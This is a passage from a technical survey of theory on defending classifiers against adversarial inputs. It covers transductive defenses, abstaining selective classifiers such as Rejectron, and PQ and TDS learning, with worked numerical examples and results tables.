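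Gosch and colleagues show that the setup has a trivial solution. The defender stores the clean graph during training and, at test time, runs the classifier on that copy instead of the graph it receives. It therefore ignores genuine new citations as well as the attacker's changes. If the classifier labeled 80% of the test nodes correctly before the attack, it labels the same 80% correctly after any attack. Gosch and colleagues call this perfect robustness, meaning that the attack does not reduce accuracy. They also prove that if the original classifier has the lowest possible error on the clean graph, adding this memory gives an optimal solution to the problem that adversarial training tries to solve.

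Nobody had proposed that defense, but Gosch and colleagues found that existing defenses benefited from a weaker form of it. Earlier work often used self-training, in which a first model labels the unlabeled nodes and a second model trains on those guesses, called pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels come from the clean graph, so they carry information about that graph into the final model. On Cora, with an attacker who could change 10% of the edges, most of the robustness that an earlier paper had credited to adversarial training came from self-training. Adversarial training alone could reduce robustness. When Gosch and colleagues combined both methods with GPRGNN, a more flexible network that can learn how much to rely on edges, the network's accuracy stayed almost constant under very severe attacks. It had largely learned to ignore the edges and reproduce the pseudo-label matching each node's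 features.

Keeping the test nodes out of training fixes this flaw in the evaluation, because the defender can no longer score well just by memorizing the training graph. Adversarial training still helped in the corrected test when paired with a suitable network. On CiteSeer, another citation network, an attack with a budget of 25% of the edges reduced the accuracy of a standard graph network from 72.0% to 45.3%, but that of an adversarially trained GPRGNN only from 73.7% to 70.1%.

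The same shortcut would work on images if the defender had stored the clean test images. The defender could match each attacked image to the nearest original and classify that instead. With a budget of 8/255, the match would nearly always be right. In Chen and colleagues' game, the defender receives only U′, which rules this out. A paper that reports transductive robustness therefore has to make clear that its defender never had access to the clean inputs.

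Graph researchers have responded to the criticism in different ways. *AuditVotes* (2025) excludes test nodes from training. *EvA* (2025) does the same for its main results but also reports transductive results for completeness. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) accepts that the older setup is flawed and keeps it only to compare methods.

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) still train with the test nodes present, but they score every attack under both orders of play by testing the model trained on the clean graph, then retraining it on the altered graph and testing again. On Cora, with a budget of one change per target node, a standard graph network made more errors after retraining under all seven attacks. Under the attack by Zügner and colleagues, for example, the error rate on the targeted nodes rose from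 29.6% to 33.5%. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and part of them may be an artifact, because the first model had classified all the target nodes correctly before the attack and any retrained model would probably get a few of them wrong. Still, these results show no sign that learning from the attacked data protects a network that has no special method for doing so.

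## The argument that a known adaptation rule gains nothing

A white-box attacker can run the adaptation rule before the defender does. If both runs give the same model, the defender's later move holds no surprise. This argument against transductive defenses has four premises:

1. The attacker knows the adaptation rule Γ, the training data and the starting model.
2. Γ is deterministic, or the attacker can predict its random choices well enough that a rehearsal gives nearly the same model.
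3. The attacker knows the whole batch that the defender will learn from.
4. The attacker can afford to run Γ as often as the search for an attack requires.

If all four hold, the defense is one fixed function G from batches to labels. The attacker can compute G for any draft of the attack and revise the draft, much as with a static model.

The fourth premise can fail in practice. An attacker who tests 100 drafts, each building on the last, must retrain the model 100 times, while the defender retrains it once. The attacker's search takes under two hours if each retraining takes a minute, but more than three months if each takes a day.

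Even if all four premises hold, the argument shows only that the defender cannot keep the final model secret, not that G is easy to fool. The best adversarially trained networks are also fixed functions that the attacker knows completely, and they still classify most attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. The value of adaptation depends on whether G is more robust than a static classifier could be.

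### One input at a time

The argument is strongest when the defender receives a single input x, keeps no memory of earlier inputs and uses a deterministic rule. We can then define

g(x) = Γ(x)(x),

which means "adapt the model to x, then use it to label x". This g gives every possible input one label, and those labels are settled before the attacker moves, so g is an ordinary static classifier. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, use this construction to turn a one-input transductive learner into a static learner with exactly the same robust error. A defense of this kind therefore cannot beat the best static classifier, provided that the static classifier may be any function and may take as long to run.

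A classifier built with a known adaptation rule can still beat the model it started from. Suppose the starting model is a threshold classifier with a cutoff of 0.5, and the defender keeps that cutoff for inputs below 0.7 but uses 0.9 for all others. Each adapted model is a single threshold, but the combined classifier, g, answers "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" from 0.9 upward. If the true labels follow this pattern, g is always right on unaltered inputs, while any single threshold is sometimes wrong. An attacker who knows the rule will look for inputs near all three boundaries, while one who studies only the starting model will miss the boundaries at 0.7 and 0.9.

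This extra freedom can make robust learning possible. In earlier work, Montasser and colleagues found classes with a small VC dimension for which no static learner can be robust if it must return a classifier from the class itself, although a learner that may return other functions can succeed on them.

Researchers can test a one-input defense by attacking g directly. Square Attack, for example, needs only the labels and scores that g returns, though its 5,000 queries per image would require 5,000 adaptations. RMC is harder to test this way because it carries its adapted model forward, so g changes after every input.

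### Why a batch is different

When the defender learns from many inputs together, G is still a fixed function, but the label it gives one input can depend on all the others.

Without an attacker, a static learner can imitate a batch learner. It sets aside half of its training examples, hides their labels and uses them as stand-ins for the rest of the batch. To label a new input, it mixes the input with the stand-ins and runs Γ. Because all the points come from the same source, the new input is a typical member of the batch, and the expected error matches that of a transductive learner with half as much training data.

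Montasser and colleagues explain why this imitation fails under attack. The stand-ins would have to be altered as the attacker would alter a real batch, and the static learner has no such examples. If it uses unaltered ones, the attacker knows which input will be scored and can concentrate on altering that one. In the transductive game, the attacker has to choose alterations for the whole batch, and the score is averaged over all of it.

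In the interval example of Goldwasser and colleagues, the defender's rule limits the attacker to five errors. An attacker who needs an error on one particular input can always get it by sending a single "yes" point, but five errors in a batch of 1,000 inputs are only 0.5%. All four premises hold, and the attacker can predict every answer but still cannot cause more than five errors.

### The best rule is never worse, but a bad one can be

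A transductive defender can always ignore the test inputs. Given any static training method, let Γ return the model it produces, whatever batch arrives. Montasser and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both use this observation to show that

lowest robust error of any transductive defense ≤ lowest robust error of any static defense.

The inequality also holds when the defender has limited computing power, because ignoring the inputs costs nothing. It can be strict, too. For any ε below 1/3, Chen and colleagues constructed classification problems on which every static learner has an error of at least (1 − ε)/2, while a fast transductive algorithm has an error of at most ε. With ε = 0.1, that is at least 45% against at most 10%. (Here ε is an error rate, not a perturbation budget.)

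The inequality compares the best possible defenses, so a defender who picks a poor adaptation rule can still do worse than one who doesn't adapt. In the earlier threshold example, the "no" points are at 0.30, 0.38 and 0.44, the "yes" points are at 0.80 and 0.85, and the perturbation budget is 0.10. Against a fixed cutoff at 0.50, the attacker can cause only one error, because 0.44 is the only point close enough to cross. Against the rule that centers the cutoff in the widest gap, the attacker can move the five points to 0.20, 0.48, 0.54, 0.70 and 0.75. The widest gap then runs from 0.20 to 0.48, so the cutoff moves to 0.34 and the defender wrongly labels both 0.48 and 0.54 "yes", twice as many errors as with the fixed cutoff.

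The defender can't detect this because the batch has no labels. Chen and colleagues observed a similar effect in RMC, which was less robust than adversarial training alone when the attacker anticipated its adaptation.

### Leaders, followers and randomization

In game theory, the leader is the player who commits first, and the follower sees that commitment before responding. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, model the defender of a spam filter as the leader, because spammers write their messages after the filter is in place. If several messages would serve the spammer equally well, the defender plans for the most harmful one.

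A transductive defender plays both roles, and a small table of error rates shows how much following can be worth:

| | Attack a | Attack b |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 40% | 10% |
| **Model B** | 10% | 40% |

A defender who has to fix one model in advance gets a 40% error rate, because the attacker picks whichever attack works on that model. A defender who sees the attack first can pick the other model and get 10%. In symbols, the two values are

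- defender fixes the model first: min over F of max over U′ of L(F, U′)
- defender picks the model last: max over U′ of min over F of L(F, U′)

The second value is never larger than the first. This is the max-min inequality, which Chen and colleagues also cite in favor of transductive defenses.

Publishing the rule does not remove this advantage. Suppose the defender announces, "I will use model B against attack a and model A against attack b." The attacker can simulate this exactly and still cannot raise the error rate above 10%. Knowing the rule helps the attacker only if the rule performs poorly on some batch.

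The defender's main difficulty is recognizing the attack. The formula for moving last assumes that the defender can choose the model with the lowest loss. That loss depends on the true labels, but a real defender sees only unlabeled inputs, which sometimes do not contain enough information to identify the best model. For example, if the attacker can move both a "no" at 0.50 and a "yes" at 0.52 to 0.51, the defender can receive two identical points, and any model that gives them the same label gets one wrong.

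Randomization can recover part of what a static defender loses by moving first. Suppose the defender tosses a coin to choose between models A and B after the attacker has moved. Either attack then causes 25% errors on average, compared with 40% against a fixed model. If the attacker could learn the result before finalizing the attack, it could again cause 40% errors.

The attacker can also toss a coin to choose between attacks a and b. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it does not matter who announces their probabilities first if both sides may randomize. In this example, the expected error is 25% either way. But seeing the actual batch helps the defender more than knowing the probabilities, because a defender who recognizes the attack still has an expected error of only 10%. Moving last therefore helps the defender unless batches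 from the two attacks look the same to it.

Chen and colleagues point out that the result of retraining a neural network can depend on random starting values, so retraining can introduce private randomness even if the defender doesn't deliberately add any.

### When computing power is limited

The fourth premise concerns the attacker's computing power, but the defender's is limited too, so a defender may hold a batch that contains all the necessary information and still be unable to use it. Cryptography deals with this situation, and two groups of researchers have used its tools to study defenses that act after the attack. In their models, the attacker may send any input, not just slightly altered ones, and the defender may flag inputs as suspicious.

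*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) defines a transferable attack as one that works on every defender with a given amount of computing power. The attacked inputs must cause more errors than a set tolerance, and every such defender must be unable to distinguish them reliably from ordinary inputs. The defender sees the inputs before computing its answers, so the definition covers every adaptation rule that fits within the computing limit, and the attacker doesn't need to know which one the defender uses.

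An October 2026 revision of *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), which adds Struss as a third author, contains a simple example of a transferable attack. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Each ordinary input contains a bit (a 0 or a 1) in plain text and an encrypted copy of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a learner can get every ordinary input right by reading the plain one. The attacker sends inputs in which the two bits are chosen independently. A defender that can't break the encryption can't tell these inputs from ordinary ones and mislabels about half of them, no matter how it adapts.

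The attacker can succeed even with less computing power than the defender. In an example from Głuch and colleagues, the inputs are points on a circle, a line through the center separates the two classes, and half of the inputs are encrypted in a way that allows computing on them without reading them. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, picks points close to it and encrypts them. The defender can't see that these points are unusually hard to classify. With the constants in their proof sketch and an error parameter of 1%, the attacker needs on the order of 100 steps of computation. A defender limited to around 10,000 steps still gets about 5% of the attacked inputs wrong, although its error rate on ordinary inputs can be as low as 0.1%.

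These examples show that moving last does not always help. They are less informative about images, because photographs have no encrypted part, and a small perturbation budget prevents the attacker from sending arbitrary inputs. Głuch and colleagues also prove that transferable attacks exist only for tasks complex enough to yield a basic cryptographic tool, namely a pair of data sources that differ greatly but look alike to anyone with limited computing power. Tasks with a bounded VC dimension have defenses that work even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

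Gluch and Goldwasser's revised paper proves that every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defense, if the side that wins may use roughly the square of the other side's computing power. The proof treats all programs up to a certain size as moves in one large game and applies von Neumann's theorem. One side must therefore have a good random mixture of programs, and relatively few programs are enough. The defense consists of a published model and a published rule for flagging inputs, with some of the rule's randomness kept private. This defense is weak because it may only flag attacked inputs at a different rate from ordinary ones. The proof does not determine which outcome holds for a particular task, such as CIFAR-10.

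The 2025 version compares two defenders who have both published a model f. After seeing the attacked inputs, one can only flag them, while the other can also compute new answers. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for classification, a successful defense of one type exists exactly when one of the other type does. A defender who can compute new answers can act as one who only flags by computing the new answer privately and raising a flag if it differs from f's answer. Because each input has only one correct label, a disagreement with a correct new answer means that f was wrong. This result supports the skeptical argument where flagging is acceptable, but it does not help a defender who has to label every input.

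The equivalence fails for generative tasks, where a question can have many correct answers, so a disagreement between two answers no longer proves that one is wrong. The revised paper constructs a task in which every question has a level, and a correct answer to a question of level ℓ is itself a question of level at least ℓ + √ℓ. Reaching level ℓ takes about ℓ computing steps, with no substantial shortcut. The attacker asks the published model a question, feeds its answer back as the next question and repeats. If training took a million steps, about 2,000 rounds are enough to reach questions that the model cannot answer. Encryption hides the level, so the defender cannot recognize these questions as unusual. But a defender who computes after receiving the question can start from the level it has already reached, and needs only about 1,000 more steps to answer it.

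The theorem is consistent with the one-input argument because it limits how much computation the published model may use per question. Without that limit, the defender could publish the program it runs on each question and call that a static model. The defender's advantage here comes from spending more computation on each question, so a static model allowed the same amount could have it too.

The 2025 version has a similar task in which the scarce resource is data. A defender who trained on K labeled examples can answer the attacker's questions by drawing about √K new examples after the attack. No defender limited to flagging can succeed, even by drawing far more examples then. Gluch and Goldwasser note that the defender could instead collect the extra examples during training, as long as it keeps them private. The defense therefore depends on data the attacker has not seen, whenever the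 defender collects it.

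## Guarantees against arbitrary test examples when the defender may abstain

The selective classifier of Goldwasser and colleagues needs no secret data, private randomness or advantage in computing power. An attacker causes few errors even if they can send any inputs and predict where the defender will abstain, so adapting after the attack gives the defender a provable advantage. This advantage depends on being able to abstain and having access to the whole test batch.

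A defender who cannot abstain has to guess whenever the attacker sends inputs so unlike the training data that either label is plausible. A defender who can abstain but doesn't see the test batch first has to decide in advance where to do so. A learned classifier nearly always makes a mistake somewhere in the region where it answers, and an attacker who finds such an input can send it repeatedly. A static classifier could avoid this by answering only where the training data determine the label, but Jyrki Kivinen showed in 1990 that such a learner needs exponentially many examples even for rectangles.

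Many real attackers ignore perturbation budgets. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Kan Yuan and colleagues examined how spammers get explicit images past content filters, for example by laying a large colored rectangle over the picture.

### The interval example in numbers

In the interval example, every training point is a "no". These points divide the line into gaps, and the defender abstains only in gaps that hold more than five test points. With 1,000 training points and 100 test points, the limit of five errors is 5% of the batch. If the attacker places a sixth point inside the true interval, the defender abstains in that gap and the number of errors drops to zero.

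The attacker can also try to make the defender abstain too often. Triggering abstention in a gap takes six points, so 100 points can trigger it in at most 16 of the 1,001 gaps. If the attacker picked these gaps blindly, about 1.6% of genuine inputs would fall in them. An attacker who has seen the original test points can do better by choosing the gaps that hold the most of them. If the training and test points come from the same source, the 16 fullest gaps contain about 25 of the 100 original points on average. Without an attack, the probability that at least one gap holds six or more test points is about 1 in 2,000.

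A higher threshold allows more errors but reduces abstentions. Raising it from five to ten, for example, allows ten errors but limits the attacker to triggering nine gaps. More generally, suppose there are n training points and n test points, and the defender tolerates an error rate of ε. The attacker can then trigger at most about 1/ε gaps, each containing on average one of the n original test points. The abstention rate on genuine inputs is therefore about 1/(εn), ignoring logarithmic factors. The product of the two rates is about 1/n, so the defender can get both down to about 1/√n.

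### How Rejectron chooses where to abstain

Most classes of classifiers have no obvious gaps, so Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for classifiers that disagree. It takes n labeled training examples, n unlabeled test inputs and an error tolerance ε.

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training examples. Let S, the region where h will answer, include every possible input.
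2. Search the class for a rival classifier c that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many test inputs in S as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, remove from S every point where they disagree, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop. Answer with h inside S and abstain outside it.

We cannot tell from the training data whether h or the rival is right, so any point where they disagree is a possible error. Rejectron abstains on such points only when h and the rival disagree on enough test inputs. In the interval example, h answers "no" everywhere and the best rival is an interval around the test points in the gap that contains the most of them, so the algorithm behaves much like the rule with gaps.

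The defender can find the rival by running an ordinary training routine on an artificial data set. This set contains n + 1 copies of each training example with its usual label, and one copy of each test input still in S, labeled with the opposite of h's answer. The best rival is the classifier with the fewest errors on this set. Misclassifying a single training example would add n + 1 errors, more than the classifier could avoid by disagreeing with h on all n test inputs. Each round removes more than εn test inputs from S, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

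Rejectron abstains on inputs far from the training data and on dense clusters of test inputs close to it. Goldwasser and colleagues compare such a cluster to early lung scans of COVID-19 patients, which might each look normal alone but suspicious as a group.

### The theorem and the order of its quantifiers

Let x be the training inputs and z the original test inputs, each consisting of n independent draws from the same source. Let x̃ be the inputs the defender receives after the attack. The theorem assumes that some classifier in the class, which has VC dimension d, labels every input correctly, including whatever the attacker sends. For any failure probability δ, Goldwasser and colleagues prove:

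With probability at least 1 − δ over x and z, for every x̃: the error rate on x̃ is at most ε\*, and the abstention rate on z is at most ε\*,

where

ε\* = √( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

Here the error rate is the share of received inputs that lie in S and that h mislabels.

Anticipation does not help the attacker because of where "for every x̃" appears in the theorem. Chance plays no further part once x and z are drawn, and if the draw is a good one, no batch breaks the guarantee, however much the attacker knows or computes. A weaker theorem might guarantee only that for every x̃, the defense works with 99% probability. The defense could then fail on a different 1% of training sets for each batch, and an attacker who had seen the training set could look for a batch that made the defense fail.

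The bound on errors is deterministic. Suppose Rejectron stopped while the test inputs in S that h misclassified still made up more than a fraction ε of all test inputs. The true classifier belongs to the class, agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with h wherever h is wrong. It would therefore have qualified as a rival in step 2, and Rejectron would not have stopped.

The bound on abstentions uses the fact that Rejectron never abstains on a training input. The region S depends only on h and at most 1/ε rivals. Classifiers from a class of VC dimension d can label the 2n points in x and z in at most about (2n)^d ways, so h and the rivals can produce at most about (2n)^(d(1/ε + 1)) different patterns of abstention on those points. Because x and z come from the same source, any given point is equally likely to be in either. If a pattern abstains on s of the 2n points, the probability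 that all s are in z and none in x is therefore at most 2^(−s). For large enough s, the sum of these probabilities over all possible patterns is below δ. The attacker can influence which pattern Rejectron produces by choosing x̃, but the bound still holds because the count includes every pattern Rejectron could produce.

The guarantee becomes more useful as n grows. With VC dimension 10 and a failure probability of 1%, ε\* is about 17% for n = 10,000, 6% for n = 100,000 and 2% for a million. The defender can also accept a higher limit on either errors or abstentions to lower the limit on the other. With n = 100,000, reducing the error tolerance to 1% raises the limit on abstentions to about 35%.

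The theorem gives no usable number for neural networks. With 50,000 training inputs and as many test inputs, ε\* exceeds 100% for any class with a VC dimension above about 1,500, and large networks have VC dimensions far higher than that.

The same bounds hold even if the attacker adds correctly labeled examples to the n genuine training examples, provided the defender repeats each training example more often in the artificial data set. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) studies such attacks in more depth, again for a learner that may abstain.

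### PQ learning and the lower bounds

Goldwasser and colleagues also analyze a milder setting, which they call PQ learning. The learner receives labeled examples from a source P and unlabeled examples from a source Q that may be entirely different from P. It must produce a selective classifier that makes few errors on future inputs from Q and rarely abstains on future inputs from P.

The guarantee limits abstentions on P, even though the inputs now come from Q, because no useful limit on Q alone is possible. If Q consists entirely of unfamiliar inputs, the defender should abstain on all of them. The abstention rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between the two sources, which measures how little they overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit can be very loose. Suppose a classifier learns 100 species of mushrooms in equal numbers, and the test photographs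 show ten species in equal numbers, nine familiar and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, yet a defender who never abstains on familiar species needs to abstain on only 10% of the photographs.

In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, the error rate falls roughly as d/n. Rejectron's bound falls only as √(d/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can do better in general. In one example of their construction, n is 100,000 and the training inputs are whole numbers drawn uniformly at random from 1 to 800,000. Ten numbers have the label "yes", all of them among the first 2,828, and the test inputs are drawn uniformly at random from those 2,828.

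The training set contains only about an eighth of the first 2,828 numbers. About 2,500 remain unseen, including about nine that are "yes", and nothing distinguishes those nine from the rest. If the defender abstains on all unseen numbers, it abstains on about 0.3% of inputs from P. If it answers "no" on them, it makes errors on about 0.3% of inputs from Q. Answering "yes" is far worse. The VC dimension is 10, so the ordinary rate d/n would be 0.01%. More unlabeled test inputs don't help, because the defender in this example already knows Q.

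The 0.3% is also well below the 6% that the theorem guarantees for the same n and d. The upper and lower bounds depend on d and n in the same way, up to a logarithmic factor, but they leave a wide range for the actual rates.

### The penalty for label noise

The theorem assumes perfect labels, and small departures from that assumption can substantially increase errors or abstentions. Suppose the best classifier in the class has an error rate of up to η on both the training and the test source. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the sum of the error and abstention rates can then be at least √(η/8) for any learner, even with unlimited data and a VC dimension of 1.

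For η = 1%, their construction uses 14 unusual inputs, each of which makes up 0.5% of the training data. All 14 are labeled "no", but one of them should be "yes", so 0.5% of the training labels are wrong. The attacker sends only these 14 inputs, in equal numbers. A defender who always answers "no" is wrong on one in 14, or about 7%, while a defender who abstains on all of them also abstains on 7% of ordinary inputs.

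Rejectron can be adapted to this setting if the defender knows η, but its guarantee becomes weak. With η = 1%, the upper bounds are about 30% for errors and 57% for abstentions, before adding the terms that shrink with more data. Image classifiers often have error rates around 1%, so the theory provides limited assurance for them.

Random label errors are less harmful than systematic ones. If each label is flipped independently with probability below one half, the defender can train a first classifier on a large additional sample, use it to correct the labels, and then run Rejectron. But the additional sample has to grow with the square of n, which soon becomes impractical.

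### Abstentions on attacked inputs

The share of received inputs on which Rejectron abstains is at most ε\* plus the share that the attacker altered. This bound allows it to abstain on every altered input, so an attacker who alters 30% of a batch may force abstention on all of that 30%.

The guarantee for unaltered inputs has a related weakness, because it limits false rejections to a share ε\* of the whole batch, not of the unaltered inputs. With n = 10,000 and a limit of 17%, an attacker who alters 8,500 inputs leaves 1,500 unaltered. These are only 15% of the batch, so the defender could abstain on all of them without exceeding the limit.

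Whether this matters depends on the application. A content filter can send rejected images to human reviewers, so an attacker who floods it mainly creates work for them, but a system that must respond to every input gets little from the guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that abstention can be unfair, for example if a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people abstains more often on others. In that case, they recommend collecting better data rather than relying on abstention.

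### URejectron and the handwritten letters

URejectron is a version of Rejectron that chooses S without using any labels. It looks for two classifiers c and c′ that agree on every training input but disagree on many test inputs, and it abstains where they disagree, whereas Rejectron compares rivals with h. Goldwasser and colleagues prove nearly the same guarantee for URejectron, and show that the guarantee holds for every true classifier in the class at once. Because S does not depend on the labels, the defender can combine it with any separately trained classifier, including one with more than two classes. However, URejectron needs a more powerful training routine and may abstain where Rejectron would answer correctly. Versions built on deep networks have since failed under attack.

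Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters and built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was ordinary lowercase letters. In the natural test set, the other half showed the same letters in uppercase. In the adversarial test set, the attacker filled the other half with 3,000 copies of one misclassified image of each letter, changing one pixel per copy by at most 4 out of 256 brightness levels.

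The experiments used the simplest form of URejectron, with a single round. A second classifier learned to tell training images from test images, and the defender abstained on images that this classifier confidently identified as test images. In both test sets, a suitable threshold gave a low abstention rate on ordinary letters and a low error rate on the images the defender answered.

For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from the training data alone when to abstain. On the natural test set, it misclassified only 0.81% of the images it answered. On the adversarial set, its error rate was 76.78%. That figure probably covers only the copied images, since ordinary letters made up half of the set and SelectiveNet almost never misread those. Any method that fixes in advance the region where it answers can fail this way, because each copy on its own looks no more suspicious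 than the first one did. The result therefore does not show that SelectiveNet is badly designed.

The experiment is a proof of concept, and its attacker did not try to get past the filter. An attacker who did could have used many different mistakes instead of eight. One of the classifiers, a random forest, had an error rate of 3.6% on ordinary letters, so the 24,000 letters set aside for testing probably contained more than 800 mistakes to choose from. The theorem covers such attackers, but only for the full algorithm, not the one-round shortcut. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that telling training inputs from test inputs is not enough in general. For example, classifiers that can only draw a straight boundary cannot separate a cluster of test inputs from training data that surrounds it.

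### Putting a price on abstention

The square-root rate results partly from how PQ learning counts abstentions. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead set a penalty of 1 for each error and a smaller fixed penalty, α, for each abstention. They count abstentions on the inputs the defender receives, not on the originals.

Their defender first trains a classifier h with no training errors, then considers every classifier in the class that fits the training labels, since any of them could be the true one. For each choice of where to abstain, the defender calculates the highest cost that any of these candidates would imply on the received batch, then picks the choice that makes this highest cost as low as possible. The defender knows everything needed for this calculation.

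Kalai and Kanade prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over the training and original test inputs, for every batch the attacker might send,

average cost ≤ α · (share of inputs altered) + ( 2d · log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ) ) / n.

The attacker may have unlimited computing power and may know h, the algorithm and even its random choices. The main step of the proof compares the defender's choice with abstaining on exactly the altered inputs, which would incur a loss of α for each one, plus the ordinary loss from classifying inputs that resemble the training data. The defender doesn't know which inputs were altered, but it picks the option with the lowest worst-case loss, so its worst-case loss can't be higher than the alternative's. The true classifier is one of the candidates, so the actual loss can't exceed the worst case.

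With VC dimension 10, n = 100,000 and a failure probability of 1%, the second term is about 0.36%. If an abstention counts as a tenth of an error and the attacker alters 5% of the inputs, the average loss is at most 0.5% + 0.36%, or 0.86%. For n = 10,000, the second term is about 2.9%, compared with Rejectron's 17%.

This does not contradict the lower bound for PQ learning, because the defender gets an allowance of α for every altered input. The defender may use up that allowance on errors as well as abstentions, so the limit on errors is in one respect weaker than Rejectron's. If the attacker alters the whole batch and α is 0.1, the bound permits an error rate of 10%, while Rejectron's limit on errors doesn't depend on how many inputs the attacker alters. Which guarantee is better depends on whether the defender can sensibly judge how bad an abstention is compared with an error. Kalai and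 Kanade say that their algorithms are not robust to small perturbations in the usual sense, although they may abstain on such inputs rather than misclassify them.

### The cost of computing

These algorithms all rely on a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labeled data set, however inconsistent the labels are. Finding that classifier is NP-hard even for some very simple classes of classifiers. Ordinary training methods can replace the routine, as in the EMNIST experiment, but the guarantees then no longer apply.

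Earlier that year, Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, had shown that a weaker routine is enough for PQ learning: a "reliable" learner, which keeps one kind of error close to zero while doing as well as it can on the other. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first divides the inputs by the trained classifier's answer. Within each part, it repeatedly trains classifiers to flag inputs that clearly come from the test source, with almost no false alarms on training inputs, and abstains on the flagged inputs.

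Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any PQ learner can be turned into a reliable learner, so the two problems are about equally hard. This places PQ learning between ordinary learning and learning with arbitrary label noise in difficulty. A simple algorithm can PQ-learn parity functions, which check whether an odd number of chosen bits are 1, although some cryptographic systems depend on parities being hard to learn from noisy labels. Conjunctions, which check whether all the chosen bits are 1, are easy to learn in the ordinary setting, but a PQ learner for them would solve a learning problem that had been open since 1984, so an efficient one seems unlikely.

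*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) made the task easier by letting the defender refuse the whole test set. The defender must accept if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and whenever it accepts a test set, its classifier must have a low error rate on that set. This approach is usually called TDS learning.

One of their algorithms compares the test set's moments, which are averages of products of the input's coordinates, with those of the known training distribution. If the moments differ noticeably, the learner refuses. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the label. Klivans and colleagues assume that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian. For halfspaces, which split the input space with a flat boundary, and several other classes, they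 obtain running times polynomial in the number of input dimensions for any fixed error tolerance. For convex sets, however, any TDS learner needs time exponential in the number of dimensions, while ordinary learners need time exponential in roughly the square root of that number.

Refusing the whole test set also gives an attacker an easy way to disrupt the service. Moment matching can reject a test set because of a shift much smaller than the error tolerance, so a few planted inputs may be enough to deny everyone else an answer.

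*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem by removing outliers. Its algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than on the training distribution. It then finds a cutoff above which nearly all test inputs are outliers, abstains on every input above it and repeats the search. Once no such polynomial remains, polynomial regression works on the inputs that are left. This gave TDS learners that tolerate moderate shifts, and the first PQ learners whose running time is polynomial in the number of dimensions for a fixed tolerance.

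The PQ learner is "efficient" in a theoretical sense. For halfspaces with arbitrary label noise, its running time is the number of dimensions raised to a power of about 1/ε⁴. With an error tolerance ε of 10%, that power is around 10,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. Without noise, the power grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but the algorithm is still too slow for inputs as large as images.

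*Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (February 2026) described PQ learning as strictly more demanding than TDS learning and extended efficient PQ learning to further geometric classes. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026) showed how to turn a TDS learner into a PQ learner. The method divides the input space into regions. The defender answers in regions where the TDS learner accepts the test inputs, and abstains in regions where test inputs greatly outnumber training inputs. A defender who can only judge whole test sets can thus learn to judge individual inputs by judging many small test sets.

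*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) combines polynomial regression with a new rule for abstaining. Its error bound multiplies the training error by a factor R, much as Rejectron's bound under label noise multiplies it by the weight on training examples. Noisy labels therefore still weaken the guarantee.

Other researchers have applied the idea beyond classification. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) presents a statistical test, inspired mainly by Rejectron, that detects harmful changes in the inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies PQ-style abstention to systems that learn to act by imitating an expert, so that they can hand control back when their environment has changed.

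### Which guarantees hold against a white-box attacker

Most of the later theory assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from some distribution Q. The attacker may choose any Q, but the definition of PQ learning fixes it before the learner draws its training examples. A white-box attacker has more power because it can study the trained classifier before choosing each input in the batch.

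| Result | Test inputs that the proof covers | Attacker who chooses the batch after seeing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejectron and URejectron | Any batch | Covered |
| Kalai and Kanade, fixed price for abstaining | Any batch | Covered |
| Kalai and Kanade, Slice-and-Dice | Independent draws from Q | Not covered by the theorem |
| Klivans and colleagues, refusing whole test sets | Independent draws from Q | Not covered by the definition |
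| Goel and colleagues, removing outliers | Independent draws from Q, with an extension | Extension to adversarial test sets for PQ learning without label noise |
| PQ and TDS results from 2026 | Independent draws from Q | Not covered by the definitions |

The entries marked "not covered" are gaps in the proofs, not known attacks, and some may be easy to close. Goldwasser and colleagues note that their PQ analysis extends to an attacker who picks Q after seeing h. The main lemma behind Slice-and-Dice holds for any starting classifier and any Q, so it should also allow Q to depend on that classifier, as long as the defender uses fresh training examples for the later steps. The lemma still would not cover a batch whose examples the attacker chooses individually, because the algorithm estimates probabilities from the test inputs, which must be a fair sample of Q.

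## Guarantees against small perturbations without abstention

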